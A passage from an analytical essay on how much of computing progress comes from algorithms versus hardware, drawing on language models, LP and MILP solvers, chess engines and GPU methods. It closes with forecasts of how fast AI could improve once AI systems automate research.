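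But both of those totals measure error in predicting text, while Millidge discusses performance on tasks. Training on more worked maths problems could greatly improve a model's maths score without making it much better at predicting web pages. A coauthor of the Gundlach paper replied in the same discussion that the paper makes no claim about what drives capabilities more broadly, and that data needn't account for the remaining gap. The periods also differ, since Millidge focuses mainly on about three years up to 2025. Algorithms could therefore explain most of the older gain in text prediction while better data explains much of the recent gain in test scores.

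### Does a shortage of data favour algorithms?

The scaling law suggests that the answer depends on what the algorithms improve. Suppose a new method makes each token as useful as two. With 20 billion tokens, the method lowers the error by 0.08 whatever the network's size, but getting the same reduction by enlarging the network becomes harder as the network grows. The table is calculated from Besiroglu and colleagues' equation.

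| Network size before the improvement | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 2.1× |
| 10 billion parameters | 7.2× |
| 100 billion parameters | no amount of compute is enough |

A method that makes every network perform like one twice its size has a compute-equivalent gain of 2 in all three rows. As the network grows, the method reduces the error by less, and so does extra compute. A shortage of data therefore lowers the return to both compute and methods that only save compute, without changing the share of the doublings due to each. The share due to algorithms rises when they get more out of the same data.

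ImageNet offers little evidence that a shortage leads to such methods, since Erdil and Besiroglu couldn't distinguish the improvement in data use from zero.

The Go program KataGo, which generates its own training data, doesn't support the idea that algorithms matter less in domains that can do this. Its methods reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 50, and its later networks used about 29 times as much compute as the first version. If both gains are measured in doublings, algorithms would account for 54% of the total (calculated), compared with 34 to 38% for language models up to 2023. However, KataGo is only one program, and its later versions may also have had better methods.

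## Does it matter how well a domain's methods run on parallel hardware?

Running well on parallel hardware lets a field use far more compute, but it doesn't determine how much of the field's progress is due to compute. Developers of neural networks can spread the work over thousands of processors. Most users of LP and SAT solvers have had to rely on gains in the speed of single processors, which have been slow since the mid-2000s.

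### Amdahl's law and the slowdown of single processors

Work is serial if each step needs the result of the one before, and parallel if different processors can do different parts at the same time. Amdahl's law gives the speed-up from using p processors when a share s of the work is serial:

speed-up = 1/(s + (1 − s)/p).

Suppose a job takes 100 minutes on one processor, and 10 of those minutes are work that cannot be split among processors. Even if extra processors cut the other 90 minutes to almost nothing, the job still takes at least 10 minutes, so no number of processors can make it more than ten times faster.

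| Serial share | 10 processors | 100 processors | 1,000 processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3× | 9.2× | 9.9× |
| 1% | 9.2× | 50× | 91× |

Amdahl's law assumes that the problem stays the same size. But people with more processors often take on larger problems, and the share of the work that must run serially may shrink as the problem grows.

Serial programs used to speed up without any change to their code. Microprocessors became about a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010, according to *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020). For most of that time, smaller transistors also used less power, a pattern called Dennard scaling, so manufacturers could raise clock speeds without overheating the chip. The pattern broke down in the mid-2000s and clock speeds levelled off. Manufacturers could still fit more transistors on a chip, but they used many of them to add cores, which help only with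 parallel work.

Graphics processors (GPUs) kept improving because they have thousands of simple cores that carry out the same calculation on different data. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (Lu and Yang, 2025) compares an Nvidia H100 GPU with 16 threads (streams of instructions that can run in parallel) of an ordinary processor (CPU). At peak speed, the GPU performs about 100 times as many operations per second and reads memory about 15 times as fast.

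### Do algorithms get more credit in serial fields?

If a field's methods are mostly serial, its usable compute should grow slowly and algorithms should account for a larger share of progress. A laboratory that trains neural networks can get roughly ten times as much compute by spending ten times as much, but a laboratory that runs a serial program can't buy a processor that is ten times faster at any price.

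The simplex method for LP should show this most clearly, because it moves from one corner of the region of allowed answers to the next, and each move depends on the previous one. The main alternative, the interior-point method, moves through the inside of the region and is only partly parallel. Yet algorithms account for about 42% of the progress in LP since 2001, which is no more than some estimates of their share in language models.

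Branch-and-bound, the method that splits a MILP problem into cases, is easier to run in parallel because different processors can take different cases. But the search starts with a single case, and a processor that hasn't received a better answer found by another may waste time on cases it could have dropped. Better algorithms can also leave less work to run in parallel. In the earlier example where the number of cases fell from 28,354 to one, a second processor would have had no case to examine.

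SAT solvers that learn from contradictions are hard to split across processors too, since each rule they learn changes the rest of the search. Algorithms account for 57% of the progress in MILP and about half in the SAT contest, which left out parallel solvers. These shares are higher than most estimates for language models, as the hypothesis predicts, but LP doesn't fit the hypothesis.

The hypothesis is right about compute but leaves out the pace of algorithmic progress. Hardware made LP and MILP solvers only about 20 times faster in 19 years, while training compute for language models grew 4.1-fold a year. If the solvers could have used compute that grew that fast, and their algorithms had improved at the same pace as they did, algorithms' share of progress would have been about 8% for LP and 13% for MILP (calculated). Algorithms' actual share is similar for language models and LP because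 both compute and algorithms improved much faster for language models.

### Linear programming on graphics processors

Since 2023, researchers have made LP much more parallel by changing the method. The new solvers use the primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG), which keeps a trial answer, x, and a price for each constraint, y. For a problem that minimises the cost c·x, where Ax must equal b and no variable can be negative, one step is

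x′ = max(0, x − η(c − Aᵀy))

y′ = y + σ(b − A(2x′ − x)).

A is the table of coefficients, Aᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, and η and σ set the size of the steps. If the trial answer supplies too little of something, its price rises, which pushes up the variables that supply it. The term 2x′ − x extrapolates the change from x to x′, and without it the steps can spiral away from the solution.

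Nearly all the work is multiplication by the matrix A, and each row can go to a different core. Interior-point methods have to factorise large matrices, which is harder to run in parallel and takes far more memory. Lu and Yang found that a GPU multiplied large matrices by vectors more than 100 times as fast as a CPU, but gave little or no speedup on average for one common kind of factorisation. Faster factorisation also doesn't speed up the serial stages of an interior-point solver, which limits the overall speedup, as Amdahl's law predicts.

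PDLP, a solver introduced in 2021, runs PDHG on CPUs. cuPDLP, introduced in 2023, is a GPU version. Lu and Yang report typical times for both solvers on 383 LP problems, solved to an accuracy of about 1 in 10,000.

| Problems | CPU, 1 thread | CPU, 4 threads | CPU, 16 threads | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 23 s | 24 s | 105 s | 9 s |
| Medium | 98 s | 43 s | 143 s | 15 s |
| Large | 1,623 s | 736 s | 946 s | 111 s |

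Sixteen threads were slower than four in every row. Adding processors can give worse performance than Amdahl's law predicts because the formula omits the time spent coordinating them. The GPU's speedup over the best CPU version grew from 2.6-fold on small problems to 6.6-fold on large ones (calculated).

The GPU solvers do less well against Gurobi, whose methods have been refined for decades. The next table compares Gurobi's interior-point method on a CPU with a newer GPU solver, both run on problems that Gurobi had first simplified. High accuracy means an error of about 1 in 100 million.

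| Problems and accuracy | GPU solver | Gurobi on a CPU |
|---|---|---|
| All 383, moderate | 5.0 s | 4.7 s |
| All 383, high | 18.1 s | 5.0 s |
| 20 largest, moderate | 17.1 s | 30.7 s |
| 20 largest, high | 56.2 s | 33.5 s |

The comparison isn't quite even, because Gurobi has a stricter stopping test and simplifications designed for its own methods, while the GPU is a much more expensive chip. Still, the GPU solver has an advantage only on large problems that don't need a very accurate answer.

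Later software widened that advantage. In *cuPDLPx*, Lu, Peng and Yang (2025) made the GPU method 2.5 to 6.8 times faster than cuPDLP on standard test sets. Among other changes, they replaced a serial search for the best step size with a constant, partly because the serial search suited GPUs poorly.

The largest speed-ups come from problems that strain an ordinary computer. The makers of the solver COPT report that a GPU solved zib03, which once took 139 days, in under 15 minutes, while an interior-point method on a CPU took 16 hours. Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (2026), in *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*, solved a problem with 1.185 billion variables in 9.9 minutes on eight GPUs. In an earlier study, PDLP took about 21 hours on a 32-core CPU, roughly 128 times as long (calculated).

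Adding GPUs doesn't always make a solver faster, because the GPUs have to exchange results after each step. On a shipping problem, Deza and colleagues' solver took 107 seconds to run 4,000 steps on one GPU and 113 seconds on four. On another problem, they made the solver 1.27 to 1.52 times faster by skipping unnecessary messages between GPUs.

GPU methods have done less for MILP. A branch-and-bound solver has to recognise cases that have no valid answer, and Lu and Tang (2026), in *H-PDLP*, say that existing GPU solvers based on PDHG still have difficulty doing this reliably. Branch-and-bound often also needs an exact corner of the allowed region, and turning PDHG's approximate answer into one can be slow. *B³-PWL* (2026) presents, as a proof of concept, a branch-and-bound solver that processes many cases together on a GPU. On 43 problems of one special type, it typically took 7.0 seconds,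 compared with 1.0 second for Gurobi on a CPU.

### Parallel training and FlashAttention

The transformer has an advantage over the LSTM partly because it suits parallel chips. An LSTM updates an internal summary after each word, so it can't process the hundredth word until it has processed the first 99.

During training, each layer of a transformer can process all 1,000 words of the passage at once instead of keeping a running summary, because the whole passage is already available. A mask stops the network from using later words to predict earlier ones. A network with 24 layers needs 24 sequential stages, however long the passage is. It loses this advantage when it generates new text, because each new word depends on the previous ones.

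Developers can keep an LSTM's chips busier by training on many passages at once, but the benefit of adding more passages eventually shrinks. If the LSTM still uses only 10% of a chip's capacity and a transformer uses 40%, the same chips perform four times as many operations in a month for the transformer. A study that counts operations would record four times as much compute, although the increase came entirely from a better design.

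Gundlach and colleagues count operations, so the 8- to 29-fold gap they found in small experiments leaves out the benefit of running well on parallel hardware. Erdil and Besiroglu also suggest that newer image networks owe some of their success to parts that are easy to run in parallel. Algorithms therefore contributed an unmeasured amount to the growth in training compute, since developers could hardly have used thousands of chips efficiently for a design that had to read each passage word by word.

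FlashAttention, a 2022 method for running a transformer's attention step, raises the same problem. Attention compares every word in a passage with every other, so a passage of 8,192 words produces a table of 67 million comparisons. The usual method writes this table to the GPU's main memory and reads it back, which can take longer than the arithmetic. FlashAttention computes the table in small blocks that fit in the chip's faster memory and never stores the whole table.

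Gundlach and colleagues list FlashAttention among advances that save time and energy without changing the number of operations. In training it even repeats some calculations, because that is quicker than fetching stored results. FlashAttention therefore counts as algorithmic progress if progress is measured in hours or dollars, but not if it is measured in operations.

### Two chess programs for two kinds of chip

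Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish both evaluate positions with neural networks, but their programmers designed them for different hardware. Leela uses a large network that a GPU can run on a whole batch of positions at once. Its tree search collects promising positions for the next batch, so it examines relatively few positions but evaluates each one thoroughly.

Stockfish relies on pruning, which is hard to divide among processors because the result for one move determines whether the program needs to examine the next. Its small network suits a CPU that evaluates positions one after another, but would give a GPU so little work at a time that it would be mostly idle. Leela's larger network would be very slow on a CPU.

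AlphaZero and Leela had already shown how strong a neural chess program could be when Stockfish's developers added their network, but the developers didn't copy those programs' large networks or switch to GPUs. Programmers can evidently adapt the same broad idea to different chips, and the result of a comparison between the two designs depends partly on which machines the organisers treat as equal.

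### The hardware lottery

Hooker argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good. She calls this the hardware lottery. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but CPUs moved data too slowly for the large matrix multiplications involved. Deep networks didn't gain wide acceptance until GPUs made them practical.

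The choice of hardware could make a very large difference. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Hooker worries that specialised chips now make it harder for unusual ideas to compete. Capsule networks, a design meant to handle rotated objects better, ran reasonably well on CPUs but very poorly on chips built for matrix multiplication. Developing a new kind of chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years, so manufacturers had little reason to build one for an unproven idea.

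The best reply is that suiting parallel hardware isn't just luck. Once clock speeds stopped rising, computing power grew mainly through extra cores, so methods that could use them had a lasting advantage. Researchers had already argued in the 1980s that neural networks needed massive parallelism. A method that doesn't suit the chips may also be reworked so that it does, as happened in linear programming when researchers replaced factorisation with multiplication.

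This reply is convincing for parallelism in general but less so for particular operations. Capsule networks, for example, might have done better if manufacturers had designed chips for them, though Hooker acknowledges that such counterfactuals are hard to test.

### Dividing the credit

The LP results show the effect of an algorithm whose merit is that it suits the chip. Lu and Yang give a typical time of 416 seconds for Gurobi's interior-point method on a CPU, for the large problems without Gurobi's simplifications. In the table, this method is assumed to gain nothing from a GPU, which is roughly fair because Lu and Yang describe the gains so far as modest.

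| Method | CPU | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Interior-point | 416 s | 416 s (assumed) |
| PDHG | 736 s | 111 s |

If the chip changes first, nothing improves until the method changes, so the algorithm gets all the credit for the 3.7-fold speed-up. If the method changes first, the solver slows down, so the chip gets more than 100% of the credit. Averaging the two orders, with gains counted in doublings, gives Shapley shares of 28% for the algorithm and 72% for the chip (calculated). The split is approximate, partly because the researchers also adjusted PDHG to run on a GPU.

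In such cases, the gain comes from using the algorithm and the hardware together, so whichever is added second, the PDHG software or the GPU, makes the whole difference. Calculating each one's historical share requires results for all four combinations of old and new algorithms with old and new hardware. For language models, nobody has published results for one of the four, an LSTM trained on as many chips as a modern transformer uses.

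## Which historical domain, if any, should guide forecasts for frontier AI models?

The record of language models is the best guide for forecasting frontier models as long as compute and research effort keep growing as they have. But no historical domain reliably shows how fast algorithms would improve if compute grew more slowly, or if AI systems did much of the research.

A reference class is a set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a typical rate. The five-year gains below are calculated from results given earlier, with the solvers' gains spread evenly over 20 years.

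| Reference class | Yearly gain from algorithms | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|
| LP, 2001 to 2020 | 12% | 1.7× |
| MILP, 2001 to 2020 | 22% | 2.7× |
| Stockfish, 2013 to 2021 | 54% | 8.7× |
| Image classification, 44-fold in seven years | 72% | 15× |
| Language models, halving every eight months | 2.8× | about 180× |

If a developer's training compute stopped growing for five years, better algorithms would make up for less than five months of the lost growth at the LP rate, compared with about three years and eight months at the language model rate. Both figures assume that compute would otherwise have grown 4.1-fold a year.

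A wrong estimate of the rate of software progress can shift a forecast by years. Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI describes Ajeya Cotra's model of when artificial general intelligence might arrive, which originally gave a median date of around 2050. The writer Scott Alexander argued that this date may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra had underestimated software progress.

### Solvers and chess

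Solvers have long, clean records, based on direct tests of old and new programs. The compute available to them also grew slowly, as it would for AI if developers couldn't get many more chips. But AI researchers depend far more on compute for their experiments, so forecasts based on solvers could greatly underestimate how much a shortage of compute would slow AI research.

Solver problems are also very narrow. In *AMA* (2021), an online question session with Cotra, a participant objected that SAT, factoring and similar fields only weakly resemble the development of general thinking abilities. The participant argued that hundreds of researchers in those fields refine solutions to very specific problems, whereas progress on general abilities might depend more on a few people who see the problem in a new way and find a fairly simple design that works much better.

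The contrast is weaker than it sounds. SAT solving had a breakthrough of this kind, clause learning, and language model developers have made many small refinements as well as adopting the transformer. But we can't tell from a few breakthroughs in older fields how often AI researchers will make them.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) still uses the record of algorithms in general, both to check estimates based on AI data and because it may suggest how fast progress would be if developers switched to a very different kind of AI. On large problems, nearly half of the algorithm families hardly improved, about a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and about a quarter doubled more than once a year. Over five years, the gains range from almost nothing to more than 32-fold (calculated), so the median family would be a poor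 guide to any particular new approach.

Stockfish has a more detailed record, because its developers estimate the Elo gain from each update. But chess programmers have one goal, winning games, while language model developers want many skills at once, some of which are hard to score. Chess may therefore be a better guide to parts of AI research with quick automatic tests, such as making training code run faster, than to AI research as a whole.

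### Image classification and language models

Image classification is much closer to language modelling. Both use neural networks on parallel chips, and compute for both grew several-fold a year. But image researchers used the same training images for years, so their past progress doesn't reflect much of what developers can gain by improving the data.

The rate is also uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu's nine-month doubling time would give a gain of about 100-fold over five years, instead of 15-fold. The ends of their interval would give gains of about 5-fold and 33,000-fold (calculated).

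The history of language models is the closest match, since it involves the same technology and many of the same developers. Forethought gives it the most weight for this reason and because the main study of language models uses more data than the studies of other AI fields. After allowing for improvements after pretraining and the falling cost of running models, Forethought estimates a doubling time of about six months, which would give a roughly 1,000-fold increase over five years (calculated).

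But this record is short, and compute grew throughout it. If most of the measured gain came from using the transformer at larger scales, as the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest, algorithms would have improved much less with constant compute.

Estimates for language models alone vary more than the five rates in the table do. If Whitfill's objection is right and the halving time is about six years, the five-year gain is 1.8-fold, about the same as for LP. At Ho's best guess of tenfold a year, it would be 100,000-fold (both five-year gains are calculated from these rates). A forecaster who uses language models as the reference class therefore still has to choose between these estimates.

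Extrapolating from a very short record can give absurd results. Forethought cites an OpenAI estimate that the efficiency of training a program to play the video game Dota doubled every 25 days. At that rate, efficiency would increase by a factor of about 10²² in five years (calculated).

### Allowing for research effort

Algorithms may improve quickly because ideas are easy to find, or because more and more people are looking for them. A model introduced by the economist Charles Jones in 1995 separates the two:

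growth rate of A = θ × E^λ/A^β.

A is the efficiency of the algorithms, E is research effort and θ is a constant. The larger β is, the more quickly ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. The exponent λ measures how much research speeds up when effort increases at a given moment.

The ratio r = λ/β is the return to research effort. Doubling cumulative research multiplies efficiency by 2^r. When A and E both grow steadily, r is the logarithmic growth rate of A divided by that of E.

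The table shows why this matters for a forecast. The gains are calculated from Jones's equation, assuming that r is 1, that doubling effort doubles the pace of research, and that language model algorithms initially improve at their historical rate.

| Research effort | Algorithmic gain over five years |
|---|---|
| Grows 2.8-fold every year | about 180× |
| Jumps tenfold, then stays constant | 53× |
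| Stays constant | 6.2× |

If effort stays constant, algorithms keep improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Even a sudden tenfold increase in effort gives a smaller gain than five more years of growth at the past rate.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises estimates of r for several kinds of software. Forethought reports the central values and adds one for algorithms in general.

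| Domain | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.8 |
| LP | 1.1 |
| Image classification | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| SAT | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Estimates for the whole US economy are much lower, at 0.25 to 0.32.

Epoch AI trusts the Stockfish estimate most because it draws on detailed data about both progress, measured by Elo gains, and effort, measured by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. The more exact estimate is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 1.1 (calculated).

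That interval leaves out the uncertainty in converting Elo to compute. Hippke's results for Stockfish 8 imply that a given Elo gain near the top of the engine's range is worth at least three times as many doublings of compute as the formula behind Epoch's estimate gives. If this were true of the whole record, r would be about 2.5 (calculated).

The other estimates from Epoch AI each rest on a single average rate of progress and a count of authors who published relevant work. The estimate for image classification ranges from 0.8 at the 5th percentile to 2.4 at the 95th. Forethought's value for algorithms in general is even rougher. Forethought divided the median algorithm family's 28% yearly improvement by the roughly 7% yearly growth in US programming jobs and computer science degrees.

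The estimates of r differ much less than the yearly rates do. LP has an r of 1.1, and one recent estimate for language models is about 1, even though their five-year gains differ about a hundredfold. If both estimates are roughly right, most of the difference in gains comes from how fast research effort grew. The LP estimate implies that effort grew only about 10% a year (calculated), while the language model estimate assumes it tripled every year.

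### When AI systems do the research

The value of r matters even more if AI systems take over research, because better algorithms would then also increase research effort. With a fixed number of chips, an algorithm that halves the compute needed to run an AI researcher lets twice as many run. In Jones's equation, E becomes proportional to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

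In an example from Forethought, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, which results in two AI researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, they need three months to complete it, and the third doubling takes four and a half months. If the second doubling takes only three papers, they need a month and a half, and later doublings come faster still.

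Progress could be rapid for a while even if r is below 1. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

Forethought guesses that r is between 1 and 4, including gains from later training and new abilities. It lowers the range to 0.5 to 2 if the amount of hardware stays fixed, since researchers could then run fewer large experiments. In its 2026 article on data bottlenecks, Forethought says constant training compute might also halve r by removing the gains from algorithms that work better at larger scales. It considers this a plausible obstacle to self-sustaining progress.

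Ho likewise argues in an essay for Epoch AI that faster software progress than older studies assumed would raise r, but that those studies also credited researchers with gains that came from more training compute. He thinks limits on compute will probably prevent an extreme acceleration. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, find a substantial chance that r is above 1 for image classification, reinforcement learning and language models. They consider the data weak and the models flawed, so they recommend experiments.

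*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues published in September 2026, tests whether the feedback is already strong enough to keep progress accelerating without more compute or human effort. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines benchmark scores into one scale. Progress accelerates on its own if

r × (extra research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1.

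Cunningham and colleagues set r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year. One unit of algorithmic progress is a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency, which they estimate adds 6.5 ECI points. Each point therefore has to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each one-point rise in a model's score has made engineers at most about 9% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Staff at Anthropic have since reported being about four times as productive with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that progress isn't yet sustaining its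 own acceleration, but that the feedback is getting stronger.

This conclusion depends heavily on r. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, while effort triples, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. If holding training compute constant halves r from 1 to 0.5, the threshold rises to about 31% (both thresholds are calculated).

AI systems could also speed up only some parts of research. Suppose two steps in training each use half the compute, and AI cuts the compute for one of them by a factor of 100. Total compute falls by just under half, and further work on that step can save almost no more. Cunningham and colleagues call the temporary acceleration from such improvements a "growth spurt". They cite an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found early improvements cheaply but made little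 further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run.

Large numbers of AI researchers may also be unable to work fully in parallel, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others. According to a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, such limits could delay runaway progress even after AI systems automate research.

Other forecasts go far beyond any historical record. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that efficiency could rise by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI systems automate AI research. The estimated gain for language models from 2014 to 2023 was 22,000-fold, or about 4.3 orders of magnitude.

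### How to choose a reference class

Forecasters first need to check whether the historical record and the forecast use the same measure of progress. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that two measures of the same ability can suggest opposite trends. It estimates that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute once errors are rare. Near the top of the scale, progress will therefore appear to fade when measured in percentage points, but may appear steady when measured in halvings of the error rate.

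In the chosen domain, compute should also have grown at about the rate the forecast assumes. The language model record needs a large correction if it is used to forecast progress with constant training compute. If algorithms improved half as fast under that condition, as Forethought suggests they might, the five-year gain would fall from about 180-fold to 13-fold (calculated). This correction is rough because nobody has measured progress in frontier models with constant training compute.

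The historical domain should also have limits on data similar to those in the forecast. The ImageNet record suits a forecast in which developers keep using much the same data, while the record of a program that learns from its own games suits one in which they can generate and check new examples. Neither covers a problem Forethought expects when AI systems invent new research methods. Models learned about the transformer from a huge number of articles and code examples written by people, but no such material would exist for a newly invented method. Forethought thinks this would slow progress but not stop it from accelerating.

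Finally, research effort in the historical domain should have grown at a similar rate to effort in frontier AI, and come from similar researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that total staff at the leading AI companies grew about two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. By July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A rate of progress measured up to 2023 doesn't include that extra work by AI systems.
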